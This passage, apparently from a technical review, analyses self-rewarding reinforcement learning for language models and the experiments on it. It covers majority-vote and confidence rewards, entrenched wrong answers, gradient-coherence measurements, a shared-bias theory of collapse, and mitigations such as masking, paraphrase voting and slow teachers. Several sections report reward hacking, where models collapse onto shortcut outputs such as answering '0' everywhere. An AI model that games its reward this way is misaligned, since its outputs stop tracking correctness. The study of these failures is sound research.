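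Pass@k comes closer to a count of the problems on which wrong answers become fixed. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* reports it for a model trained on programming problems, using the gap between its two most probable tokens as the reward. Between updates 80 and 105, the model's pass@32 on AIME 2024 fell from 76.7% to 60.0%, or from 23 of the 30 problems to 18. On at least five problems, then, a correct answer that used to appear in 32 attempts no longer did. These were mathematics problems and the model was training on code, so the loss is a side effect of a general decline. It does not show that rewarding votes or confidence reinforced a particular wrong answer.

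Training can also move answers the other way. He and colleagues trained a model with TTRL on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, then compared the accuracy of its single responses with that of the original model's majority vote.

| Accuracy on AIME 2024 (%) | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, vote of 32 | 38.4 | 49.2 |
| Original model, vote of 1,024 | 37.3 | 50.8 |
| Single responses after TTRL | 48.9 | 68.1 |

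If training had only made the models give their original majority answers more often, single responses could not have become more accurate than the original majority vote over 1,024 responses. The 7B model beat that limit by 17.3 points, equivalent to about five problems, and the 1.5B model by 11.6 points, or about three and a half problems. The extra accuracy must have come from problems on which the original majority was wrong.

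So a wrong majority is not always permanent, even when the model trains on that problem. But Wu and colleagues found leaks in AIME 2024, so some of the new answers may be memorised ones that the model rarely produced before, which makes the result hard to generalise. The totals are also net figures, so they could include problems on which a correct minority answer disappeared, as long as gains elsewhere were larger.

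### Removing the wrong votes

These experiments all observe what happens to wrong answers. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when wrong majority answers are kept out of training. They trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on DAPO-17k. One run used gold rewards, another used majority votes, and the third used majority votes but gave a problem zero weight if the winning answer didn't match the answer key. Each run made two passes through the data with eight responses per problem, which comes to about 278,000 responses per run.

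Accuracy rose and then fell rapidly under plain majority voting, but it stayed stable when the wrong votes were masked. The same pattern appeared with Phi-4-mini-instruct, a small Microsoft model, and on logic puzzles.

Masking supports the view that wrong votes caused the fall in accuracy, because it changes the suspected cause and leaves the other settings alone. If something else, such as too high a learning rate, fully explained both the wrong votes and the falling accuracy, the masked run should have failed too. The timing is also consistent with this view, since the share of correct votes in the unmasked runs was already falling before accuracy dropped sharply.

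The masked run most resembles training on gold rewards with some problems left out. When the majority answer is correct, majority voting gives each response the same reward as the answer key would, and when it is wrong, the mask removes the problem. The model therefore receives only correct rewards, and the answer key determines which problems it trains on. The result shows that the model stays stable when the mask removes its errors, but not that self-training would be safe for a model that made few errors.

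The mask removes updates as well as errors, since a problem with weight zero contributes no update. A control that dropped an equal number of problems with correct votes would show whether fewer updates alone delay the decline. Runs in which Wang and colleagues corrected only a limited number of wrong labels, chosen at random, still collapsed, which is some evidence against that explanation.

The experiment doesn't show which wrong votes caused the collapse. The mask applies throughout training, so it removes the reward for the mistakes the model started with and for any new ones. If a model began to drift towards answering "0" to everything, for example, the mask would remove the reward for that as soon as "0" won a vote. The collapse without the mask could therefore have begun with old mistakes that became fixed and made other answers worse, or with a new shortcut that the votes then rewarded.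 Masking only the problems with wrong majorities at the outset would separate these two explanations. The experiment also doesn't track individual problems, so it is evidence that wrong votes cause collapse, but only indirect evidence that each wrong answer becomes fixed.

In a second version of the test, Wang and colleagues shrank an update almost to nothing whenever votes and gold rewards gave different advantages. On most models this did about as well as gold rewards. The exception was Phi-4-mini-instruct, which, without a KL penalty, tended to collapse both in this version and under ordinary GRPO. This suggests that collapse can have causes other than wrong votes.

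The logic puzzles are an extreme case because the untrained 1.7B model solved only 0.8% of them. Training on votes raised this to 3.6%, while training on gold rewards raised it to 20.9%. Because the model rarely answered correctly at the start, most majority answers were bound to be wrong, and training on votes had few correct answers to reinforce.

### Confidence in right and wrong programs

Another sign of entrenchment would be a rise in the model's confidence on wrong answers as well as right ones. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* looked for this in programming. Its main experiments trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 6,753 contest problems. Each update used 16 responses to each of 64 problems, with no KL penalty. Four runs used confidence rewards: self-certainty, average entropy, mean log-probability and the gap between the top two tokens, here averaged over the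 whole response. A fifth used gold rewards from running the programs against tests.

The confidence rewards did well at first. Average entropy reached 16.6% on LiveCodeBench after 30 updates, above the 15.4% that gold rewards reached after 100. All four then levelled off or declined, and self-certainty fell furthest, to 9.3% after 200 updates. The model's behaviour had changed a great deal by update 100:

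| | Early in training | Confidence rewards, update 100 | Gold rewards, update 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 7,300 | 731–1,049 | 5,300 |
| Self-certainty | 23.8 | 30.6–36.2 | 24.5 |
| Density of reasoning words | 12.5 | 4.2–5.3 | 11.4 |
| Repetition ratio | 0.001 | 0.017–0.030 | 0.002 |

The model had largely stopped reasoning before it wrote its programs. An appendix to the study describes a different outcome for three of the four rewards, where responses were about 8,000 tokens long, close to the limit, after 150 updates or more. The two descriptions conflict unless the responses first shrank and then grew again. In both, the model's predictions had lost nearly all their entropy.

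The same model had stayed stable when He and colleagues trained it on mathematics with majority votes as the reward, so a model that is stable with one internal reward and task can fail quickly with another.

To test whether confidence still indicated correctness, the code study sampled eight solutions to each LiveCodeBench problem from two models at update 105, one trained on self-certainty and one on gold rewards. It then compared the confidence of correct and incorrect solutions using the *rank-biserial correlation*, r. Among all pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution, r is the share in which the correct solution has the higher confidence minus the share in which the incorrect one does. It is 1 if the correct solution always has the higher confidence and 0 if each does equally often.

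On all four confidence measures, r was lower in the model trained on self-certainty than in the gold-trained model. Its confidence scores were higher for both correct and incorrect solutions, and the gap between them was narrower. The other three confidence rewards had the same effect. The comparison is not with the model before training, but gold rewards had barely changed self-certainty (24.5 against 23.8), so the difference comes mostly from the confidence rewards.

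*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* attributes the weaker separation to a uniform rise in confidence. But adding the same amount to every score would not change their order, so it would leave r unchanged. Confidence in incorrect solutions must have caught up with confidence in correct ones. This is a worse problem for the reward than a uniform rise, which GRPO subtracts out.

### Why the mathematics result was the opposite

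Zhao and colleagues had found the reverse with Intuitor on MATH500, where self-certainty predicted correctness better in the model trained on it than in the gold-trained model. Careless replication is unlikely to explain the difference, because Xuandong Zhao and Dawn Song worked on both studies.

A more likely explanation is the length of training. Intuitor's main run ended after about 52,000 responses. The code study measured confidence at update 105, after about 107,500 responses. At update 50, its model had trained on 51,200 responses, about as many as in Intuitor's run, and its accuracy under self-certainty was near its peak of 15.2%. The two measurements may come from different stages of the same process, and measuring r at update 50 would test this. Intuitor's run also used a KL penalty and lowered the learning rate near the end, both of which would keep its model closer to its starting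 point.

The tasks also differ. After training, Intuitor's model solved about 61% of MATH500, while the code model solved about 15% of LiveCodeBench at best. A reward for confidence mostly strengthens correct responses if most responses are correct, but on LiveCodeBench far more of the programs it could strengthen were wrong. A fluent, conventional program can also be wrong because it mishandles one case, and that error will barely change a confidence score averaged over hundreds of tokens.

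Neither measurement shows what happens on a single problem, because both pool responses to many problems. Suppose a model always answers an easy question correctly, with a self-certainty of 16. On the question about the divisors of 36, its self-certainty is 12 when it wrongly answers eight and 13 when it correctly answers nine. Every correct response scores higher than every incorrect one, so r is 1. After training, the model never answers nine, and its self-certainty has risen to 18 on the easy question and 14 on the wrong answer. The value of r is still 1, even though the model now always gets one of the two questions wrong. Intuitor's favourable result is therefore compatible with entrenchment. The code study's result does not prove entrenchment either, since confidence could rise on wrong programs overall without any particular one becoming more common.

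The results also depend on the model. In the code study, Qwen3-4B scored 41.5% on the same LiveCodeBench problems when trained on self-certainty and 34.6% when trained on gold rewards, and the lead lasted to the end of the run at update 105. On newer LiveCodeBench problems, the scores were nearly equal, at 26.3% with self-certainty and 26.5% with gold rewards. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* suggests that a sufficiently capable model can benefit from confidence rewards without severe collapse. But Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, which is larger, did worse with all four confidence rewards than with gold rewards, so size alone can't explain the difference.

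On the 1.5B model with a longer response limit, training with random rewards gave 15.2% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 14.5% for the best confidence reward and 18.5% for gold rewards. Random rewards also beat all four confidence rewards on AIME 2024. On the 7B model, they did about as well as the confidence rewards. The study did not test random rewards on Qwen3-4B, the only model on which self-certainty won.

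### Whether gold rewards can undo the damage

If errors become fixed, they should be hard to remove by later training on correct answers. The code study tested this by training models on confidence rewards and then on gold rewards for 40 updates. The table shows the best LiveCodeBench accuracy each model reached. A model trained on gold rewards from the start scored 15.4%.

| First reward | Switched at update 50 | Switched at update 105 |
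|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 15.1% | 12.0% |
| Average entropy | 15.1% | 14.8% |
| Mean log-probability | 14.3% | 13.9%, then down to 12.9% |
| Gap between top two tokens | 14.6% | 14.2% |

Models that switched to gold rewards early nearly caught up. After a late switch, two of the four were only slightly behind, and one of these, trained on average entropy, was still improving when the run ended. The study's claim that gold rewards cannot repair late checkpoints is therefore too strong for these two, though it fits the models trained on self-certainty and mean log-probability, at least within 40 updates.

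Recovery is probably difficult because gold rewards can strengthen a correct response only if the model still produces one. If the correct answer to a problem has a probability of 35%, a group of 16 responses will almost certainly include it. If earlier training has reduced that probability to 0.1%, only about 1.6% of groups will. The rest produce no update, and the correct answer can then become more likely only through training on other problems.

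## How errors on different problems cancel or add up

GRPO sums the gradients from every problem in a batch and applies the sum to one set of parameters. Suppose a batch contains the question about the divisors of 36, which the model usually gets wrong by answering eight, and another on which it usually drops a minus sign. The two wrong votes push the parameters in different directions that are probably almost unrelated, and in a big batch such errors largely cancel. If the model instead tends to answer 0 whenever it is unsure, the wrong votes on many problems push the parameters in the same direction, and the errors add up. *Error coherence* is the degree to which wrong votes on different problems push in the same direction.

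When a model is updated on a batch of problems, most of the change in its output for any one problem comes from the other problems. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang) tested this by moving Qwen3-1.7B-Base a small step along one problem's gradient. The output for that problem changed only 1.7 to 1.9 times as much as it did after a step along another problem's gradient. In a batch of 64 problems, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in its output on the three models tested. The paper measured change by KL divergence, which for small steps grows with the square of the shift, so the share would be nearer 4% to 9% on a linear scale.

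### Comparing two rewards on the same responses

Wilson and colleagues used five Qwen and Llama models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, to sample 16 responses to each of several hundred problems. For every response, they stored the gradient of its log-probability, compressed to 65,536 numbers. An update is the sum of these gradients weighted by the responses' advantages, so they could compute the update that any reward would have produced from the same responses. They compared updates by their cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones.

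Even two gold updates are far from parallel if they come from different problems. When the researchers split the problems into halves, the gold update from one half had a cosine of only 0.37 to 0.84 with the gold update from the other, depending on the model. They corrected for this noise with

c = X / √(Y · Z)

where X is the cosine between the majority-vote update on one half and the gold update on the other, Y compares gold with gold, and Z compares votes with votes. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, X is 0.834, Y is 0.842 and Z is 0.831, so c is very close to 1. Across the five models, c ranged from 0.997 to 1.013, and every 95% interval included 1. (Sampling error can push the estimate above 1.)

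This figure describes the average update over an unlimited supply of problems. For a real batch, they split the majority-vote update into two parts:

G_vote = (1 − β) · G_gold + E

Here β is the *shrinkage*, the fraction of the gold update that is missing from the vote update, and E is the *misdirection*, the part of the vote update at right angles to the gold update. Shrinkage acts roughly like a lower learning rate, whereas misdirection changes what the model learns. On Qwen3-4B-Base before training, the vote update went slightly further in the gold direction than the gold update did. The misdirection was 0.43 times as long as the gold update, and the two updates were 22° apart. After 20 training steps on votes, the misdirection had fallen to 0.24 and the angle to 14°.

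The length R of the misdirection, relative to the gold update, follows from how vectors add:

R² = ε · (s_e² / s_g²) · [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g]

In this formula B is the number of problems in the batch and ε is the share with a wrong majority. The typical length of one problem's error is s_e, and that of one problem's gold gradient is s_g. The average alignment between two problems' errors is ρ_e, which is the error coherence, and ρ_g is the same quantity for gold gradients. Suppose 40% of majorities are wrong, s_e equals s_g, and ρ_g is 0.02:

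| Problems in batch | R if ρ_e = 0 | R if ρ_e = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 256 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| 2,560 | 0.09 | 0.41 |

A bigger batch removes incoherent errors however common they are. Coherent errors leave a floor, here 0.40, that no batch size gets below.

The measured errors belong in the first column. On Qwen3-4B-Base, ρ_g was 0.022 for problems with a correct majority and 0.007 for problems with a wrong one. The coherence of the vote errors was 0.0004 and 0.0002, about the same as for a random reward, and it stayed at that level after 10 and 20 steps, so a wrong vote is easily outweighed. In the first training batch, 76 problems had a wrong majority, and to a first approximation the update from votes still raised the expected gold reward on 82% of them.

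The agreement is less impressive than a cosine of 1 suggests. At the first step, the grader could not extract an answer from a third of the model's responses, and both rewards give such responses 0. Both updates therefore train the model to finish its response and put the answer in the right place, which is much the same for every problem. Repeating the comparison with a reward for format alone would show how much of the agreement this explains.

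The main comparison also leaves out groups whose responses all earned the same gold reward (92 of the 256 on this model), although votes often still produce an update on them. Including these groups barely changed c, which was 0.985, but raised the misdirection from 0.43 to 0.75. By the paper's formula, that widens the angle from 22° to about 28°.

### Random flips and flips by a shared rule

Wilson and colleagues corrupted gold rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base to separate the number of errors from their structure. In one version they flipped rewards at random. In the other they flipped about the same share by a rule, marking the longest correct responses wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right.

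| Share flipped | c, random flips | c, flips by length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

If each reward flips with probability ε, the expected update is (1 − 2ε) times the gold update. At a 30% error rate, it is 40% as long as the gold update but points in the same direction. The length rule's errors add up because it favors shorter answers on every problem, and at the same error rate its update points slightly away from the gold update.

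Random noise still makes training less effective. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes GRPO runs in which 10% of wrong answers were rewarded and 20% of right answers were not. Training that corrected for these error rates beat uncorrected training and came close to training on clean rewards. At 50% random flips, the factor 1 − 2ε is zero and the rewards carry no signal, so *Checking the Checkers* describes an apparent collapse at that rate as a failure to learn.

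Experiments of this kind cannot show what happens when a model trains on its own mistakes. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) went beyond independent flips by including noise that affected a whole group of responses at once, but it redrew the noise each time a problem came up. In contrast, a model that miscounts the divisors of 36 will probably miscount them the next time it sees the problem.

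### Confidence rewards do worse than votes

Self-certainty, the reward in Intuitor, agreed with gold less well than votes did. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, c was 0.90. On Qwen2.5-7B it was only 0.54, but it rose to 0.96 when Wilson and colleagues controlled for response length, so most of that gap came from a length bias. This fits what Zhao and colleagues saw with the same model, which broke down early under their original settings as it continued into unrelated problems. On the two instruction-tuned Llama models, the length-controlled values were 0.79 and 0.76.

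The proposed explanation is that a confidence reward favours the same kind of response on every problem, so its errors on different problems point in the same direction. A majority vote differs from the answer key only where the majority is wrong, and those errors are mostly specific to the problem. A trained reward model, which is an outside checker, also fell slightly short, with c at 0.98.

Error coherence alone is a poor gauge of when self-generated labels can replace an answer key, because the size of the errors and their angle to the gold update also matter. The paper concludes that coherence, not the error rate, is the deciding factor. But in its own table, the reward model's errors had a coherence of 0.054 and its update nearly matched the gold update, while a reward for response length had a lower coherence, 0.014, and a c of −0.42.

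### Where training on gold rewards still leads

Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base once on votes and once on gold rewards, with the same problems at every step. The two runs ended with different results despite agreement at each update. The table gives the gains on MATH500 after 20 steps.

| Gain (percentage points) | Votes | Gold rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of single responses | 23.7 | 26.2 |
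| Accuracy of a majority vote of 64 | 2.6 | 9.9 |

Training on votes made single responses almost as accurate as training on gold rewards did, but improved the majority answer only about a quarter as much. Of the 134 hardest problems, 66 had a wrong majority answer at the start. After training on votes, 13 of these had a correct majority answer, and 3 of the other 68 had gone from right to wrong. The 20% correction rate was nearly three times what resampling alone produces. The model had not trained on these problems during the run, so the corrections must have come through parameters shared with the problems it did train on.

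The gold run's lead seems more likely to come from effects that build up across updates than from misdirection in single updates. With the batch doubled to 512 problems, the gold run still led by 3.7 points in majority accuracy at step 10, although the 95% interval just included zero. On the training problems, the gap between the majority-vote reward and accuracy grew from 9 to 15 points in the vote run but stayed at 9 to 10 in the gold run, so the vote run was putting more weight on wrong majorities.

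Wilson and colleagues looked for this build-up by comparing the errors in the updates at steps 3 to 11. The average cosine between the errors at two different steps was 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.40 for gold gradients. The sum of the errors also grew slightly faster than a random walk would (p = 0.005).

If these cosines stayed constant and every step's error had the same length, the accumulated error after 500 steps would be about four times as long as in a random walk. The gold component would have grown much faster, so the ratio of the error to the gold component would level off below one. A constant cosine of 0.03 could make votes less effective than gold rewards, but training would collapse only if the errors later became more aligned with each other or the gold component became weaker.

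The run was too short to show either. It lasted 26 steps and used about 106,000 responses, roughly half as many as Shafayat and colleagues' DAPO run used before it began to fail. It also covered less than a quarter of the training problems, so it was unlikely to repeat any.

### Larger training sets collapse and small ones do not

He et al. found that larger and more varied training sets were less safe when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on majority votes with random subsets of DAPO-17k, using 32 problems per update and 600 updates per run. We would expect the opposite if incoherent errors cancel.

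| Problems in training set | Times each problem came up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 600 | Stable |
| 128 | 150 | Stable |
| 512 | 38 | Reward hacking |
| 2,048 | 9 | Reward hacking |
| 8,192 | 2.3 | Reward hacking |
| 16,384 | 1.2 | Reward hacking |

Because the number of updates was fixed, run length cannot explain the difference, though it could have in their comparison of four whole collections. They repeated the three smallest sizes with three random seeds. Every run on 512 problems collapsed, but none of the runs on 32 did. In the runs on 32 problems, agreement quickly approached 100% while accuracy on those problems stayed high.

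The test-time run on 40 AMC problems, which used all 40 in every update, also fits the pattern because it levelled off without collapsing. But its problems differ in kind as well as number from those in the declining DAPO-17k run, so the subset experiment is clearer evidence.

Training on a small set protects the model's general ability but not its answers to the problems in the set. The answers to the 32 problems with wrong majorities stayed wrong, and according to Wang and colleagues' analysis, sampling more responses per vote could not have corrected them. Local overfitting, the explanation given by He and colleagues, also does not explain why training on hundreds of problems together should push the model towards a common answer.

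### A shared bias that reinforces itself

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation. Take a problem with two possible answers, + and −. The model answers + with probability p, and z is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). With REINFORCE and three responses per vote, the average push on z is

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The last factor, 2p − 1, is the difference between the probabilities that the vote rewards a response of + and a response of −. A response of + wins unless both other responses are −, so it earns the reward with probability 1 − (1 − p)². A response of − earns it with probability 1 − p². The push is zero at an even split and otherwise favours the more likely answer, which is ordinary sharpening. It peaks at 0.096 when p ≈ 0.79 and shrinks to zero as the answer becomes certain.

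Now let N problems share a parameter v, so that the log-odds of problem i are

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

The parameter uᵢ affects only problem i, and λ measures how strongly v moves every problem. In a language model, v could stand for a preference for short answers or for a particular number. On average, each problem then moves at the rate

dzᵢ/dt = (η/N) · F(zᵢ) + ηλ² · ⟨F⟩

where t counts updates, η is the step size and ⟨F⟩ is the average of F over all problems. The first term is the problem's own sharpening. It shrinks as N grows, because each problem comes up less often. The second term does not shrink, because every problem in every batch moves v.

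If half the problems lean towards + and half towards −, with equal strength, ⟨F⟩ is zero and the pushes on v cancel. But this balance may be unstable. Suppose the probabilities of + are 0.60 and 0.40, and chance shifts them to 0.62 and 0.42. The pushes become +0.057 and −0.039, so their average is positive and v moves further in the direction of the shift. If the probabilities start at 0.95 and 0.05 instead, the same shift in log-odds makes the average push negative, and the bias shrinks. A shared bias therefore grows while p is between about 0.21 and 0.79 on these problems, and shrinks once the model is more confident in either direction.

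So two processes race. Sharpening takes the problems out of the undecided range, and until it does, the shared bias keeps growing. By then the bias has grown by a factor of e^Λ, where

Λ = λ² · N · G and G = ln(F* / F(a))

Here a is the size of the log-odds at which the problems start, F(a) is the push at that point, and F* is the maximum push, 0.096. If the bias starts at size δ, it becomes large enough to flip answers when the number of problems exceeds roughly

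N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² · G)

With more problems, sharpening is slower, so the bias has more time to grow. With λ = 0.1 and problems starting at 62% against 38%, G is 0.51 and the critical number in Ding's simulations is 536. This is close to He and colleagues' threshold only because λ was set to 0.1, and nobody has measured λ in a language model.

The simulations started with the majority answer correct on 80% of problems, and their results supported the formula. Above the critical number, the reward approached 1 while accuracy fell to 50%, because every problem ended with the same answer. Reducing λ from 0.28 to 0.035 raised the critical number from 60 to 5,750, which is more than the inverse square predicts. Increasing the batch size sixteenfold multiplied the critical number by only 2.2. Problems that started outside the undecided range never flipped, even in runs ten times longer. GRPO gave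 almost the same critical number as REINFORCE.

In the simulations, larger groups were safer: going from 3 to 16 responses per vote raised the critical number from about 550 to 1,557. But in experiments on language models, He and colleagues found that training with larger groups collapsed sooner. Both results can hold because larger groups also make the vote pick the leading answer more reliably. With nine responses instead of three, F rises 2.2 times as steeply from an even split, so the shared bias initially grows faster. A larger group could therefore cause collapse sooner on a training set far above the critical number, as DAPO-17k may be.

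### A small network and the predictions that failed

Ding then tested the theory on a two-layer Transformer trained to predict whether the first three of six digits have a larger sum than the last three. The model learned first from some correct labels, then from its own votes. One version had a strong shared direction. Ding built the other so that swapping the two halves of the input always reversed its preference, which cancels any push towards the same answer on every input.

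None of the 168 runs of the version without a shared direction collapsed. When Ding added a shared bias at least as strong as the effect of a problem's own update, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. This is good causal evidence that collapse onto one answer needs a shared direction, at least in a network this small. In the ordinary version, collapse became more common with more training problems and less confident starting models.

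The quantitative predictions did much worse. Ding measured the strength of the couplings before training and used the measurements to simulate each run. The simulations put the risk of collapse on the correct side of 50% in 71% of cases, while always predicting collapse would have been correct in 73%. They ranked runs by risk fairly well, but they predicted an average risk of 46%, while the actual collapse rate was 71%. The prediction that confident models are safe also failed. One network started with G = 0.000, which implies almost no growth in the shared bias, and still collapsed in 17 of 42 runs.

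The theory's predictions are off partly because the couplings change during training. In the theory, a protective coupling means that sharpening one problem also raises the model's confidence in its existing answers to others. If this coupling is strong enough, training should not collapse, however many problems it includes. In one network, the coupling fell from 0.42 to 0.07 after a single pass through the data. The couplings changed much less in the ordinary networks, so these changes do not explain why those networks collapsed more often than predicted.

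A remedy derived from the theory also failed. Ding added a *marginal-entropy bonus*, β · H(p̄), where p̄ is the average probability of + over a batch, H is entropy and β is the bonus's weight. It rewards the model for using both answers equally often across problems. The theory predicts that a weight above one half stops the shared bias, and in the network no run with a weight of 0.5 or more collapsed onto a single answer. Accuracy still fell to chance. The network became confident and gave each answer about half the time, but it followed an arbitrary rule unrelated to the sums. The bonus had blocked one shared direction, which let the next strongest take over.

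### Whether the accounts fit together

The cancellation that Wilson and colleagues measured is compatible with the instability that Ding describes. In Ding's balanced starting state, the pushes on the shared parameter cancel exactly, so a measurement at that moment would find no coherent error. The bias starts as noise and grows in proportion to its own size, so it could stay undetectable for many updates before rising quickly. The cosine of 0.03 between errors at different steps could reflect either the early part of such growth or a small, constant bias, and nine steps are too few to distinguish them.

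In Ding's model, learning on one problem can't supply the right answer to another, so the model can't produce the repaired majorities in Wilson and colleagues' run. Their formula for misdirection covers only a single update, so it leaves out the feedback in Ding's model. The batch sizes differ too. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the shared part of the gold signal becomes larger than the part specific to each problem at about 43 problems per batch, and He and colleagues used 32. By the formula, incoherent errors would be about twice as large relative to the gold update with 32 problems as with 256. But batch size can't be the whole cause of collapse, because He and colleagues' stable runs also used 32.

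Wilson and colleagues warn that errors may accumulate when the same prompts return, and they recommend fresh, diverse ones. Yet in He and colleagues' experiment, the stable runs repeated each problem 150 or 600 times, and the run that barely repeated any collapsed. The warning holds for entrenchment, since a wrong answer that wins the vote on every visit is reinforced each time, and other problems may not cancel this. But a small set can avoid collapse because the answers to each problem soon become unanimous, and its error then stops changing the shared parameters. Repetition alone doesn't prevent collapse, since a run that saw 512 problems 38 times each still collapsed. Avoiding collapse seems to depend on whether the answers become unanimous before a shared bias has had time to grow.

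An experiment on a large pretrained model could test this. Ding proposes measuring the couplings on a small language model and checking whether they predict the threshold in training-set size. A more decisive version would train a large model on votes twice, once with 128 problems and once with several thousand, keeping the number of updates equal and continuing until the larger run collapsed. At every checkpoint, researchers would use a withheld answer key to compute the error in the update, as Wilson and colleagues did, and measure how closely the errors at different steps align. If a shared bias causes collapse, that alignment should start near zero in both runs and rise in the larger one before accuracy falls. Repeating the larger run with the shared direction removed from each update would then test whether the bias causes the collapse. If the model still collapsed and no other shared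 direction had taken over, Ding's explanation would be wrong for that model.

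## Tests of ways to prevent self-reinforcing errors

Researchers have mostly tried changing the internal reward so that it is lower for unsupported answers, even when they are confident or unanimous. They have also tried stopping training early and supplying correct answers for some problems. Their tests usually track average accuracy, which can miss errors becoming entrenched, as it did when He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems where the majority answer was wrong.

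### Votes across paraphrases

*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) takes the label for each question from answers to a different wording of it. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, rewrites each training question without changing the mathematics. The model being trained answers each version eight times, and the majority answer to each version becomes the pseudo-label for responses to the other.

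Using paraphrases helps with errors that depend on wording. Suppose a model usually says that 36 has eight divisors, but correctly finds nine ways to arrange 36 chairs in equal rows. The two majority votes then push the model toward different answers, and neither answer wins on both versions. But if the model makes the same mistake on both versions, both votes give eight and the label is still wrong. A model that answers 0 to everything also earns the full reward, because it answers 0 to the paraphrases too.

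On the MATH problems, training with crossed labels stayed stable, while training with majority voting, self-certainty or entropy collapsed. On DAPO-14k, the English part of DAPO-17k, training with crossed labels collapsed too. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the results differ because MATH questions can be rewritten in more varied ways. But the DAPO-14k runs also lasted about twice as many updates, so the MATH runs may have ended before they could collapse.

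Much of the benefit may come from having more questions. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 89.8% on GSM8K after training on the original MATH questions with majority-vote labels. Adding the paraphrases, with each version labelled by its own majority, raised this to 93.5%, and swapping the labels between versions added another 0.2 points. Swapping helped Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct more on MATH500, where the paraphrases raised the score from 46.8% to 48.0% and swapping raised it to 50.2%.

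### A slowly updated teacher

The second version of Co-rewarding takes its labels from a teacher, a copy of the model that changes more slowly than the model in training (the student). After each update, the teacher's parameters move a little towards the student's:

θ_teacher ← α · θ_teacher + (1 − α) · θ_student

The value of α rises from 0.99 to 0.9999, so the teacher covers 1% of the distance per update at first and 0.01% at the end. The teacher answers each question eight times, and its majority answer is the label.

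If the student starts answering 0 to everything, it gets almost no reward until the teacher's majority answers change too. A fixed answer key also removes the immediate reward for this shortcut, even when many of its answers are wrong. But the teacher starts out as the original model. If that model usually answers, wrongly, that 36 has eight divisors, the student is rewarded for eight from the first update. Because the teacher changes slowly, the error tends to persist. The method should therefore protect better against collapse to a single answer than against errors the model already makes.

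The teacher version stayed stable on both training sets. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-8B-Base after training on DAPO-14k.

| Source of labels | MATH500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.6 | 87.2 | 61.8 | 24.6 |
| Model's own votes | 78.6 | 91.7 | 50.0 | 11.3 |
| Votes on paraphrases | 78.4 | 88.0 | 51.2 | 11.9 |
| Frozen teacher | 78.0 | 88.4 | 51.7 | 15.9 |
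| Slowly updated teacher | 80.6 | 94.0 | 54.4 | 16.4 |
| Slow teacher and paraphrases | 81.6 | 92.3 | 53.8 | 17.7 |

The slow teacher scores two points higher than voting on MATH500 and about four points higher on AMC, though the voting run collapsed, so its scores here probably come from an earlier checkpoint. Compared with training on gold rewards, the slow teacher scores higher on GSM8K, the easiest test, but six to eight points lower on the other three.

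### Agreement between the steps and the answer

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) introduces CoVo, a method that uses the reasoning as well as the final answer. CoVo splits each response into steps. At each step, it measures the probability the model assigns, given the text so far, to every final answer that appeared in the group of responses. *Consistency* is the share of steps at which the response's own answer is the most probable. *Volatility* measures how late in the response a different answer was still the most probable.

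Suppose two responses about the divisors of 36 have five such points each. The first response gives 9 as its final answer, and its leading answers are 8, 9, 9, 9 and 9. Its consistency is 0.8, and its volatility is zero because the leading answer differs from the final one only at the starting point. The second response gives 8 as its final answer, and its leading answers are 8, 9, 9, 8 and 8. Its consistency is 0.6 and its volatility is 0.4.

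All n responses with the same final answer share one reward:

r = (1/n) · √[ (Σ cᵢ cos vᵢ)² + (Σ cᵢ sin vᵢ)² ]

where cᵢ is the consistency of response i and vᵢ its volatility, which the formula treats as an angle in radians. Volatility has little influence here. It lies between zero and one, so it can lower the reward by at most about 12%. If all the responses with an answer are equally volatile, it has no effect at all, and the reward is just their average consistency. CoVo adds a bonus for steps that the model found unlikely, to keep the responses varied.

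Results on MATH and on MMLU, a general knowledge test, support the signal: correct responses tended to settle on their answer early, while incorrect ones switched between answers for longer. But this pattern is an average, and a model that reliably multiplies the wrong numbers will favour its wrong answer from the first line and earn a high reward. If every response gives the same answer, consistency is perfect by definition, because there is no other answer to favour.

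CoVo raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 47.0% to 51.2% on MATH500, close to the 51.8% that GRPO reached with gold rewards. With CoVo, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached 68.2%, compared with 65.4% before this training with worked examples in its prompt. Zhang and colleagues trained the CoVo models with Reinforce++, a variant of REINFORCE with clipping. These scores are encouraging, but they do not show whether the reward would stay useful in longer training.

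### Voting combined with self-certainty

*Two is better than one* rewards each response for both its self-certainty and the share of the group's readable answers that match its own. Each reward had failed when used alone on Qwen2.5-1.5B. With the agreement reward, GSM8K accuracy fell from 71.8% at update 120 to zero at update 140, and the responses grew longer. With the self-certainty reward, the responses shrank to short templates. Combining the two should reduce the reward from either shortcut.

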